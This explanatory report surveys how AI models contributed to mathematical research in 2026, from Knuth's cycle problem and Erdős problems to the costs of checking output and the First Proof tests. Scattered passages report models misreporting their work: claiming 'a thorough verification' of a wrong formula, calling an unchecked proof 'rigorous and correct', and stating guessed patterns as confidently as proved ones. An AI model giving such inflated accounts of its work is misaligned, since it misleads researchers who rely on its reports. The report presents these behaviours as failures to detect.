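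Stappers gave Claude the problem in Knuth's exact words. The only guidance Knuth reports from this session was a bookkeeping rule that required Claude to update a file called plan.md after every program it ran, before doing anything else.

The file lists 31 explorations. Claude first tried simple formulas, then a search through all possibilities for m = 3. The search was far too slow, because there are six ways to assign the arrows at each of the 27 points to the three trips, giving 6²⁷ combinations. At exploration 15, Claude sorted the points into m layers by s, the remainder of i + j + k after division by m. Every arrow leads from one layer to the next, so this made the choices easier to organise. A random search found individual solutions, but after exploration 25 Claude wrote "Need pure math", having concluded that such searches would not produce a general construction.

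Exploration 27 came close, producing three round trips that each worked alone, but some of them shared arrows. Exploration 29 ruled out this whole approach. Exploration 30 returned to a solution from exploration 20 and showed that the choice in each layer depended on only one coordinate. Exploration 31 turned this into a short program that worked for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11.

One of the three trips follows these rules:

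- In layer 0, add 1 to i if j = m − 1, and otherwise to k.
- In layer m − 1, add 1 to k if i = 0, and otherwise to j.
- In every other layer, add 1 to k if i = m − 1, and otherwise to j.

For m = 3, the trip can start at 022 and continue through 002, 000, 001, 011, 012, 010, 020 and 021. These are all nine points with i = 0. The next point is 121, the first with i = 1.

Stappers tested the program for every odd m up to 101, and Knuth then supplied a proof. He observed that i changes only in layer 0 when j = m − 1, so the trip stays among the points with i = 0 until it meets that condition. Each time it returns to layer 0 before then, k has gone up by 2 (in the example, k is 0 at 000, 2 at 012 and 1 at 021). Steps of 2 around a circle of m values reach every value if m is odd (but only half of them if m is even), so for odd m the trip covers every point with i = 0 before it moves on. Knuth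 gave similar arguments for the rest of this trip and for the other two. He also showed that exactly 760 rules of the same general type, including Claude's, work for every odd m above 1.

The session took more attention than is apparent from the log. Claude sometimes stopped on random errors, and Stappers had to restart it, which lost some of the earlier search results. After every two or three programs, he had to remind it to record its progress. None of this needed mathematical skill. A scaffold could do much of it, as in Mishra-Sharma's cosmology project.

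Claude did worse on the even case at first. It found solutions for m = 4, 6 and 8 but no pattern, and when Stappers asked it to continue, it eventually could no longer write and run its own programs correctly. In a second attempt of about four hours, it spent the last part mostly speeding up its search instead of looking for a construction. It made more progress after Stappers suggested a solver from Google's open-source toolkit, but it still did not find a general rule.

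On 4 March, another of Knuth's friends, Ho Boon Suan, sent him a rule for even m ≥ 8 that GPT-5.3-codex had generated. Ho had tested it for every even m up to 200 and for some values up to 2,000. He then gave the newly released GPT-5.4 Pro a link to Knuth's note and asked it to prove the rule. The result, *A proof for the even closed-form rule in Claude’s Cycles* (2026), is dated 6 March and uses the same layers as Claude's solution. The rule is trivial in all but two of them, and those two join the simple loops from the other layers into full round trips.

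Ho told Knuth that he had not edited the 14-page paper, and Knuth called it apparently flawless. A model had now written a proof for the even case, as Knuth himself had for the odd case about a week earlier, though the model had his proof to learn from. Keston Aquino-Michaels soon found a much simpler construction for even m by using GPT and Claude together. The main text of Knuth's note still describes the even case as open, and only the postscripts report these solutions. *Hamilton decompositions of equal-side directed tori* (2026) cites two further papers on the problem by SangHyun Park and a formalization in Lean from September.

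### Gowers tries Nathanson's problems

In 2025, Gowers found GPT-5 useful mainly for small, well-defined questions. He made what he calls "a fairly large revision" to this view after an experiment in spring 2026. *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026) explains that papers on relatively new quantities in combinatorics often raise more questions than their authors have time to study, so some of the questions are probably not very hard. For the experiment, he chose a paper of open problems by Mel Nathanson, an expert on sums of whole numbers.

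If we add every pair of numbers in a set, including each number with itself, the set {0, 1, 2} gives five different sums and {0, 1, 3} gives six. A set of k whole numbers gives at least 2k − 1 different sums and at most k(k + 1)/2, and every value in between is possible. Nathanson had shown that numbers up to 2ᵏ − 1, which is about a million for k = 20, are enough to reach any of these values, and asked whether smaller ones would do.

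ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced a construction in which the largest number grows only like k², the best possible rate. Its construction and Nathanson's both combine a run of evenly spaced numbers, which has few different sums, with a Sidon set, in which the sums are all different. Gowers thinks Nathanson's proof implicitly uses powers of 2 as its Sidon set. The model used a more efficient one, of a kind specialists already knew.

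Gowers then asked about sums of h members instead of two. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had worked out which numbers of sums are possible when k is large, but his sets contained numbers exponentially large in k. ChatGPT improved this in two stages.

| Question | Earlier bound | New bound | Time to find the argument | Time to write it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of two members | 2ᵏ − 1 | Quadratic in k | 17 min 5 s | 2 min 23 s |
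| Sums of h members, first stage | Exponential in k | Exponential in k^α, for any α > 1/2 | 16 min 41 s | 47 min 39 s |
| Sums of h members, second stage | Exponential in k^α | Polynomial in k | 13 min 33 s, plus 9 min 12 s to check some technical claims | 31 min 40 s |

The two stages together took just under two hours, and about two-thirds of that was spent on the write-up. Gowers says his "mathematical input was zero" and he did nothing clever with the prompts. But he decided what to ask next, and when the model reported that some technical claims still needed checking, he told it to check them.

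The model may have received mathematical help from Rajagopal. His construction relied on sequences such as 1, 4, 16, 64, which grow very quickly. By his account, he asked ChatGPT, through Gowers, whether sets of much smaller numbers could have similar numbers of sums. He did not know whether such sets existed, but in asking he identified the part of the construction that had to change. Gowers does not print the prompt. If it included this question, an expert did an important part of the decomposition, and the result would not count as autonomous on a strict reading.

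ChatGPT's answer was still surprising. Rajagopal needed sets in which a few different additions give the same total, and he needed to control how often this happens. In his sequences, these coincidences come from relations like 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 + 0 + 0 + 0. ChatGPT kept pairs of the form u and 4u, but took the values of u from a set of much smaller numbers whose short sums never coincide by accident. This gives about half as many useful coincidences as Rajagopal's sequences, which is enough for the rest of the proof.

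Rajagopal called the first stage a routine modification of his own work. He called the idea behind the second "original and clever" and said he would have been very proud to find it after a week or two. Most of the remaining proof follows his paper. He judged the result almost certainly correct, and Gowers relied on that judgment because he would have had to study Rajagopal's paper before checking the proof himself. Gowers compared the result to a perfectly reasonable chapter of a PhD thesis in combinatorics.

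### An Erdős problem and no other information

Liam Price supplied even less than Gowers. He is 23 and has no advanced mathematical training, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that he gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of an Erdős problem. He used a single prompt and didn't know which problem he had solved, according to heise online's *Creative solution*.

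The problem concerns primitive sets, in which no member divides another. The primes form such a set, and so do 6, 10 and 15. Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured in 1966 that if all the members of a primitive set are very large, the sum of 1/(a log a) over every member a can't be much more than 1.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reports that the model took about 80 minutes to find the solution and another 30 to write it up. The proof uses a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current position. Roughly, the process visits a series of numbers in which, for any two, one divides the other. It can therefore visit at most one member of a primitive set, so the probabilities of visiting each member add up to at most 1. The rest of the proof connects these probabilities to the fractions in the problem.

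Specialists had to judge whether the proof was correct and whether it mattered. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in an online forum for Erdős problems that the work revealed a previously undescribed connection between how whole numbers are built from primes and the theory of Markov processes. He thought this would be a meaningful contribution well beyond the original problem. Other people later verified the proof in Lean. Price could not have made Tao's assessment, and a Lean check would not have shown him whether the method was new.

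Price didn't have to find a good problem either, since Erdős and his colleagues had posed this one and others had put it on a public list. Tao said that current models are very good at searching long lists of problems for easy ones, but he also described the results as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" (quoted in Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026).

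### A nose for progress

Price's result could mean that models no longer need an expert to steer them, or that this problem happened to need no steering. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, suggests how we might tell which explanation is right. He wrote the post in August, days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. He noticed that almost all of the most famous results by models are examples or counterexamples, which involve finding an object with a certain property, rather than proofs that something always holds.

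Gowers doubts that the logical form of the problem explains this. Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. Formally, this means there is a number N beyond which the claim holds, but nobody thinks of the result as finding an example of N. Models can also prove difficult general statements, though their strongest results of that kind have mostly been less impressive.

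Gowers thinks the method of search matters more. A model knows a great deal of mathematics and can make many failed attempts quickly. This should help when a mathematician would test a stock of standard examples, or choose an object at random and show that it probably works. It should help less when the search has to be guided. A mathematician might guess an object, find out why it fails and use that to make a better guess, or try to prove the opposite of what she wants and see where the proof breaks down. She then has to judge whether she is making progress. Gowers calls this ability a "nose", and expects it to matter most when there are too many possibilities for even a computer to try.

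GPT-5.6 Pro gave Gowers the impression that models don't yet have this skill to the same degree. Its responses often didn't answer his question but offered a supposed reduction to a narrower one, and this could happen five times in a row without obvious progress. He suggests that published proofs may be poor training for this skill because they leave out the dead ends. He expects models to improve quickly, and The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* points out that some coverage wrongly made him sound like a sceptic.

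Claude's log for Knuth's problem only partly fits his account. Most of its 31 explorations failed, and these failures took little time because the whole session lasted about an hour. But Claude also gave up on random search after exploration 25 and looked for a structural argument, which is the sort of decision that requires a sense of which approaches are promising. It showed much less of that sense on the even case.

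Mathematicians who don't start from a list of well-posed problems may have gained less. Aaron Pixton (2026), a mathematician at the University of Michigan, wrote in August that 2026 was the year some interactions with language models became a net benefit to his mathematical understanding, though the effect was still relatively small. The models mostly save him time on writing code and finding papers, which never took up much of his working time.

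### What passed to the model

Once someone has stated a problem precisely, the model can now often split it into subproblems itself. Liu and colleagues set six subproblems, whereas Stappers and Price set none. Models also wrote complete proofs that needed little editing, while Dobriban and Ryu spent much of their time in 2025 finding and repairing gaps.

It is less clear how much of this is due to better models. GPT-5 proved Schmitt's theorem without help late in 2025, only weeks after Ryu had to steer it closely on Nesterov's method. The model was much the same, but Schmitt's problem had a short proof from standard facts. The even case of Knuth's problem comes closest to a repeated test, since one model got stuck and others solved it within days. But those models had a different user, and Ho could give GPT-5.4 Pro both a working rule and Knuth's analysis of the odd case.

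People chose the problem in every case, though Price only had to copy one from a list. People also gave the final verdict, sometimes with help from Lean. When the person who wrote the prompt was not an expert on the problem, they needed someone who was. Gowers needed Rajagopal, who happened to have written the paper the model was building on.

People also decided what to do with each answer. Gowers moved on from sums of two members to sums of h members, and Stappers asked for the even case after the odd one. Price had no further question, but Tao, Jared Lichtman and several others, with Price as a co-author, used the idea behind the proof to settle another conjecture from 1966.

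## What does it cost to filter and check the output, and how far does that limit the gain?

Accounts of successful projects rarely record how many wrong answers people had to read. A few researchers have counted or catalogued the wrong answers they got, which makes it possible to estimate how much time a model saves after subtracting the time spent checking its work.

### How an answer fails

The most obvious fault is a false step. In *The AI Research Assistant*, Bui-Thanh (2026) describes asking a model for a formula derived by repeated integration by parts. The model wrote that it had completed "a thorough verification", but its formula lacked several factorials. A false step can also undermine later work. A sign error in one of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 led to the withdrawal of that paper and two others that depended on it, The Indian Express reported.

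A valid proof can also answer the wrong question. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives many examples from a run of Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems. Aletheia did not have the definitions used by the website that lists the problems, so it often took a technical term in a different but equally valid sense. Sometimes the listed problem was misstated. Aletheia found a correct, nontrivial solution to problem 75, which is about infinite graphs, but outside experts noticed afterwards that Erdős had meant something else. The website had accurately copied the problem from one of his papers, where he had misstated it.

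Compilers of problem lists run into the same difficulty. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems, considered including Vaught's conjecture, a well-known problem in logic. It reports rejecting the problem because the version in its source follows trivially from the continuum hypothesis, an extra assumption about infinite sets.

Even a correct answer to the right question may not be new. According to Bubeck and colleagues, "open" on the Erdős website roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one. Aletheia solved problem 1089, but an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already answered it, and the people who wrote the remark seem not to have known that it solved an Erdős problem. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A model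 may absorb such a solution in training and later reproduce it without credit, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". They searched Aletheia's reasoning logs for direct copying, but no one can tell from the logs what the model had absorbed during training.

Finally, an answer can be correct, apparently new and too easy to matter much. Problem 654 asks whether, among n points in the plane with no four on a circle, at least one must have almost n different distances to the others. Aletheia answered no with a short construction. It puts half the points on the horizontal axis, at positions like 2ʲ and −2ʲ, and the other half on the vertical axis, at 3ᵏ and −3ᵏ. From any point on the vertical axis, 2ʲ and −2ʲ are equally far away, so the n/2 points on the horizontal axis give only n/4 different distances. The other points on the vertical axis add fewer than n/2, and the same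 argument works for points on the horizontal axis. Every point therefore has fewer than 3n/4 different distances to the others. A circle through four of the points would require a power of 2 to equal a power of 3, which is impossible. Feng and colleagues remark that such a simple answer makes one wonder how carefully anyone had thought about the question.

### From 700 problems to five new answers

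Feng's team ran Aletheia for a week in December 2025 on all 700 problems that the website then listed as open. They could not read 700 answers themselves, so they relied on Aletheia's built-in verifier, which passed 212 answers as potentially correct.

Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, then narrowed the 212 to 27 candidates. They worked quickly and accepted that some of their judgments might be wrong. A smaller group of specialists studied the 27 closely and consulted outside experts when a proof was correct but might not be new.

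| Outcome | Answers |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Passed Aletheia's verifier | 212 |
| Ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended | 12 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but not for the question Erdős intended | 50 |
| Correct and for the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new (included in the 13) | 5 |

The verifier had passed all 200 of the answers that people could grade, but 137 were flawed and only 63 were correct. Of the correct answers, 50 missed the intended question, which even a perfect verifier of proofs would not have caught.

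Of the 13 useful answers, five pointed to a solution already in the literature and three were rediscoveries. The other five seemed new, but only two of them settled a whole problem, and one of those followed immediately from published results. The team thought none of the five was worth a paper by itself, but the best, on problem 1051, led to a paper after people and AI systems generalized it together.

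The longest and most difficult step was finding out whether a solution already existed and whether it answered the intended question. The team had expected checking the proofs to be the hard part. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five because of earlier literature, not mathematical errors.

The figure of 13 out of 700 doesn't measure Aletheia's success rate. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, points out that the 13 include literature searches as well as new proofs, and that nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open. The team also graded only the answers that the verifier had passed, so the other 488 may include some good ones.

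### Hours per useful answer

The study reports the number of answers but not the hours spent checking them, so this example assumes the hours. It assumes that a mathematician needs one hour for a first judgment of each answer and another ten hours to study each of the 27 shortlisted answers closely, including the literature search. It also assumes that without the verifier, people would have read all 700 answers and shortlisted the same 27.

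| | With the verifier | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| First reading, at 1 hour each | 212 hours | 700 hours |
| Close study of 27 answers, at 10 hours each | 270 hours | 270 hours |
| Total | 482 hours | 970 hours |
| Per useful answer (13) | 37 hours | 75 hours |
| Per apparently new answer (5) | 96 hours | 194 hours |

The verifier halves the time it takes to get a useful answer. It saves no time on the close study, so it helps less when first readings are quick. If each first reading took 15 minutes, the time per useful answer would fall only from 34 hours to 25.

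The calculation also assumes that the verifier rejected no useful answers. If it had wrongly rejected 18, each needing ten hours of close study, then reading everything would have taken about 37 hours per useful answer too. The filter would still have saved 488 hours of first reading, but it would have discarded more than half the useful answers.

Verifiers are improving, but how people use them still matters. When Bui-Thanh asked a model to check a proof by two of his students, it immediately called the proof "rigorous and correct", which made him suspicious. He then told it to go through the algebra line by line, and the detailed check it produced greatly sped up his own review.

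A newer program called OSVerify works similarly. One agent looks for possible errors, and another tests whether each is real. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that in each of the 11 OpenAI preprints in one comparison, OSVerify found mistakes that OpenAI's internal model had overlooked. In a number theory paper, it found an error that three frontier systems had missed over 12 rounds of review. Liu, a mathematician at Stanford, says that OSVerify is one of his group's own systems and that the comparisons were selected. They are good evidence that a careful search finds errors that a general request misses, but they don't show how many errors OSVerify itself misses.

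### Five solutions and a list of mistakes

In the summer of 2026, Jaideep Sai Padhi began working through a collection of challenge problems that the combinatorialist Doron Zeilberger and his collaborators had posed over several decades. Padhi had taken only one university mathematics course, in multivariable calculus. In *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics*, Padhi (2026) reports five solutions and partial progress on two more problems. Claude produced the mathematical ideas, the proofs and all the code. Padhi chose the problems, ran the computations, decided when to give up on an approach, and looked for errors.

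One of the problems is about Chomp, a game played on a rectangular bar of chocolate. A player picks a square and removes it along with everything below it and to the right. Whoever has to take the poisoned square in the top left corner loses. The first player can win on any bar larger than one square, but the classic proof doesn't show how. Zeilberger, who credits his computer as Shalosh B. Ekhad, asked for a bar with at least three winning first moves. The answer is a bar of 10 by 42 squares. Padhi had a second computation derive the three moves again, and then a separately written program confirm them.

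Padhi adopted each of his checking rules after an error that the rule would have prevented. His main rule was to compare every result, as early as possible, with a number known from another source. For one problem, Claude had built a chain of five reductions and checked each link only against the one before. A twenty-line script then compared the whole chain with seven exact values, two of which Claude had never been shown. All seven agreed. If they hadn't, Padhi would have known at once that the chain was faulty.

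He also tried every new tool on a solved problem before using it on an open one, and found that a routine in a computer algebra library failed on the library's own examples. To learn why a search found nothing, he had the program count the candidates before comparing them with the data. If there were none, the search was too narrow, but if there were some and all failed, the problem was probably set up wrongly and a wider search would have wasted time.

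His catalogue of errors shows why he needed such rules.

| Error | How it looked | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| A limit in the code was too low | A sequence that was correct up to about its 104th term | Fitting a formula to the whole sequence |
| The code used rounded decimals where it needed exact fractions | A search with no solution at any size | The count of candidates |
| A sign was wrong in a formula for an exponential | Two days of slightly wrong output | The discrepancy was exactly twice a known term |
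| An extrapolation stopped too early | A constant that seemed to have settled, but was wrong from the eighth digit | Recomputing it from scratch |
| Five values suggested a rule | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, so presumably 11 | The next value was 12 |

Claude reported patterns based on five values with the same confidence as identities it had confirmed symbolically. Padhi therefore labelled his claims as proved, machine-verified or supported only by data. After meeting an obstacle, Claude also tended to propose a "new" approach that contained the same obstacle in different notation. Padhi learned to ask Claude what result would show that an approach was wrong. If Claude had no answer, the approach was almost always an old one.

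Padhi reports that he found every error in his list by comparison with an independently known quantity, and none by reading. That partly reflects his background, since a specialist might have noticed some of them on the page. It also reflects a weakness in the protocol, which works best for problems that produce numbers. Two of the conjectures he reports as proved depend on a long argument about random walks. Computing the constants to ten digits supports the conjectures but doesn't verify each step of that argument. Padhi uses "proved" to mean that the paper gives a complete argument, which a specialist still has to read.

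### What Lean takes over

A Lean proof removes much of that reading, because people need to check only the formal statement and its definitions. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao et al., 2026) describes a system that resolved a problem in commutative algebra that D. D. Anderson posed in 2014. One agent wrote the proof in ordinary mathematical language, and another translated it into Lean and filled the gaps, with essentially no human involvement.

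Until recently, writing a formal proof often took too much work to be worthwhile. Formalizing Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres took about 20 work-years, The Indian Express reports. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. That proof already existed, so Claude only had to translate it.

The translation ran to 13 million lines. Mathematicians call the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human original the de Bruijn factor. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggests that it is very large in theoretical computer science. Since nobody can read millions of lines, trust in the proof depends on the kernel, the program that checks it, and Lean has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* says the usual protection is to run the proof through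 several versions of the kernel written in different programming languages, because they are unlikely to share a bug.

In November 2026, Lean's developers and the community around its library, Mathlib, checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had found with Claude. They certified all 17 million lines within a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers had been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof.

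This case was unusually favourable because Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody had to judge from scratch whether the formal statement was correct. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Readers have less protection against an incorrect statement when the author of the proof also writes it. Liu notes a dispute over whether the formal statement behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result from September captures the informal claim.

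In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) recommends a division of labour: "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." In the Aletheia study, checking the question was a large part of the work. Fifty proofs were valid but missed what Erdős intended, and Lean would have accepted formal versions of all of them. Lean also can't check whether a theorem is already known or matters to anyone.

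In the worked example, even perfect proof checking would save less than a third of the human time. Suppose a check had rejected every false proof without taking any human time, leaving the 63 correct ones. If people spent an hour on each to see whether it answered the right question, and ten hours on each of the same 27 shortlisted answers, the total would be 333 hours. Each useful answer would then take 26 hours instead of 37.

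### The limit on speed-up

Suppose a project would take T hours without a model. People keep a share h of the original work, which takes hT hours. The model does the rest k times faster than they would, in (1 − h)T/k hours. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new time:

T / (hT + (1 − h)T/k) = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

If people keep a quarter of the work (h = 0.25) and the model does the rest ten times faster (k = 10), the project takes 0.25 + 0.075 = 0.325 of its original time, which makes it about 3.1 times faster. Even if the model took no time at all, people would still have to do their quarter, so the speed-up can never exceed 4. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program can run when only part of it can be split across many processors.

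| Share of the work people keep | Model 10 times faster | Model 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

When the human share h is 0.25 and the model's speedup k is 10, reducing h to 0.1 helps much more than making the model ten times faster again.

Aaronson thought that GPT-5 had replaced a week or two of work with half an hour. If it replaced one week, or 40 working hours, that step became 80 times faster. But if the paper would otherwise have taken ten weeks, including the week for this step, the formula gives a speedup of only about 11% for the whole project.

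So far the calculation leaves out work that exists only because of the model, such as reading its wrong answers. If this work adds a share c of the original time, the speed-up becomes 1/(h + c + (1 − h)/k). With h = 0.25, k = 10 and c = 0.25, the speed-up drops from 3.1 to 1.7. If c is above 0.675, the project takes longer than it would have without the model. Feng and colleagues complain that claims of AI "accelerating science" are usually based only on the successes and leave out the time people spend on wrong answers, subtle errors and literature searches. They expect the balance to improve.

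### When the formula doesn't fit

The human share of the work can change. In June 2026, Terence Tao wrote that AI was completing almost every formalization task in one of his number theory projects within hours, as *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026) reports. Only weeks earlier, skilled volunteers had needed weeks to claim and finish such tasks. Most mathematicians never formalized their proofs, so faster formalization doesn't directly save them time, but it does when a Lean proof replaces a careful reading by an author or referee.

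When authors spend a smaller share of their time on checking, they can also leave more work for others. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, told The Indian Express that it's wrong to hand the community a "deluge of unverified proofs" and expect researchers to check them without pay. An author who posts unchecked output may finish ten times faster, but the field as a whole may lose time if every reader has to check it.

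The formula also assumes that people wait while the model works. If they can switch to another project instead, only their own hours limit how many projects they complete. With h = 0.25, a person could then reach the limit of four times as many projects even if the model is only ten times faster.

A more serious problem is that the formula compares two ways of doing the same project, but when attempts take less time, people try problems they would otherwise have left alone. Nobody was going to spend a working day on each of 700 obscure Erdős problems, which would have taken 5,600 hours. Under the hours assumed above, people using Aletheia spent 482 hours, or about 41 minutes per problem.

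Whether this was a good use of time depends on how valuable the answers are. Feng and colleagues say that the right expert could easily have solved any of the questions they answered. If an expert needs a day for such a question, 96 hours of checking per new answer is a poor use of time. But nobody knew beforehand which of the 700 problems were easy or who the right expert was, and Aletheia's main contribution may have been to provide that information.

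Padhi's project has no baseline. He says that Claude without supervision would have produced "a confident and substantially incorrect document", and that he could not have solved the five problems alone, so no value of h or k describes how much time the model saved him.

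## How well do models do on research problems without an expert's guidance?

In 2026, several groups gave AI systems research questions with no hints and nobody to discard bad ideas, then checked the answers. The best system solved 60% of the problems in one test and 3% in another. The gap is mainly due to how different the problems were. None of the groups ran the same system on the same questions with an expert steering it, so the tests give only indirect evidence of how much an expert's guidance helps.

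### Ten questions from unpublished work

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians posed ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They had already proved each answer in roughly five pages or less but had never shown the answers in public, so a model could not look them up. Most of the questions came from lemmas, intermediate steps in longer papers whose main results the mathematicians considered beyond current systems. They had tried about twenty questions on Google's and OpenAI's models. A question qualified only if it fit on a page in a form the models could understand and the models had not found an earlier answer that the mathematicians had missed.

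One of the ten problems is about networks. Suppose we give each member of a network a number and, for each connection, square the difference between the two members' numbers. A group of members is "ε-light" if, whatever the numbers are, the connections inside the group contribute at most a fraction ε of the sum of these squares. In a network where everyone is connected to everyone else, a group of two or more is ε-light only if it contains at most a fraction ε of the members. The question is whether every network has an ε-light group at least some fixed fraction of that size.

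The team posted its answers in encrypted form and released them about a week later, on 13 February. Until then, anyone could try the questions with any system. The team did not grade the attempts, so mathematicians discussed them online until they reached a rough consensus.

In the authors' tests, the best public models struggled with many of the questions when given one try at each. AI companies reported better results. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that an internal model probably answered at least five of the ten correctly. OpenAI had counted a sixth answer as likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Google DeepMind's Aletheia solved six, according to Balko and colleagues.

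OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that its model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts, and they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs after experts commented. For some questions, they picked the best of a few attempts. The model solved two questions at first and at least three more as its training continued.

Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* objects that such hints were strictly against First Proof's rules. The organisers later wrote that they had not enforced any rules about how people worked on the questions. Either way, OpenAI's five answers don't show what its model could have done alone, and OpenAI concedes that the process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation.

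### The organisers run the test

The Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* reports that some answers to the first ten questions were nearly impossible to check, and that the organisers often couldn't tell how much people had coached the AI. For the next ten, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran every system themselves. They gave each system the problems as text files and 24 hours to return its solutions, with no further contact. Only systems that used publicly available models could take part. The four entrants were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three scaffolds from universities.

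Thirty specialists refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them, and at least two read each one. A solution passed if the editors rated it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. Referees could call a mathematical gap minor only if they were confident that an expert could fix it without anyone needing to check the repair. Poor writing or missing citations could not make a correct proof fail. Nature described the test as the first to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

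| System | Main model | Solutions that passed | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zürich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 10 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

Together, the systems solved seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil returned nothing on problem 6 because of a technical fault. The other two systems based on GPT-5.5 Pro solved it, which is probably why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credits the best system with "six or seven". Technical faults also corrupted Momus's run.

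Moonshot solved the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro but cost 41 times as much. ProofCouncil cost 27 times as much as ChatGPT and solved two problems that ChatGPT could not. One of these, about a heat equation with random noise, had taken three mathematicians four to five weeks. ProofCouncil found a different proof, which all three referees rated essentially flawless. A scaffold like ProofCouncil can therefore do some of what a guiding expert does, but spending more doesn't reliably produce better mathematics.

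The problems that took people longest were not always the hardest for the systems. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy made a serious effort over four to five months to prove the result in problem 6, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro proved it for $11. Larry Guth spent about a third of his working time over two weeks on problem 4, which concerns maps between four-dimensional boxes, and no system solved it. ChatGPT deduced its answer from the statement it had to prove, which it wrongly attributed to one of Guth's earlier papers.

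However, the comparison with Greene and McCoy makes ChatGPT look better than it should, because ChatGPT was given the stronger statement. Greene and McCoy proved only a special case in 2020 and did not realise until 2023 that they could prove something stronger.

Richard Schwartz's problem was a variant of his own theorem about how short a strip of paper can be and still form a Möbius band (a loop with a half twist). Before the test, he wrote that a good graduate student who knew his published proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his proof, and two reused his labels without citing the paper they came from. An expert guiding a model often contributes by knowing which earlier paper to build on, but these systems didn't need that help.

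A solution could pass without answering the whole question. In one problem, each shareholder in a company votes yes with probability p, independently of the others. The task was to find every p for which the chance that the yes votes hold at least a fraction p of the shares is always at least p, however the shares are divided. The value p = 0.4 fails because, with three equal shareholders, at least two have to vote yes, and the chance of that is only 35.2%. The problem's contributors could prove this bound only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, using a partial result on an old conjecture. ProofCouncil missed that connection but proved the bound for p = 1/k with any whole number k, and for p = 2/k with k at least 6. The referees judged its work correct and novel, though neither ProofCouncil nor the contributors had found every value of p.

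The share of seven in ten depends heavily on how the organisers chose the problems. They tested several public models on the candidate problems for up to 30 minutes, and the models solved none of the final ten, which kept out the easiest problems. They also required each problem to have a human proof of at most eight pages, which kept out the hardest.

### Counting the failures

Suppose a company announces that its model has solved ten open problems. If the model tried twenty, a mathematician could reasonably give it her next problem and expect a useful answer, but if it tried ten thousand, doing so probably wouldn't be worth her time. Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that announced solutions are "a numerator without a denominator". Anyone testing a model can supply the denominator by choosing the problems in advance and reporting the result for every one.

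Readers need to know more than the size of the list. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) presents the claim that AI can do research mathematics with blanks for the expense, the human supervision, the fields of mathematics and the success rate. News stories about a solved problem usually give only the field.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, has built two lists of unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes the broader one, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which Epoch launched in July 2026. Working mathematicians proposed the problems, and a board of three reviewed them. Even in the lowest of four tiers of importance, a problem must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. Each problem must also call for a solution that a computer can check, such as a whole-number solution to an equation. Epoch runs each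 model four times on each problem, with up to a million tokens of output per run.

Epoch guesses that between 10% and 40% of the problems on this list have no solution that its programs could confirm, for example because the required object doesn't exist. It also removes problems once someone solves them, so it doesn't publish percentage scores.

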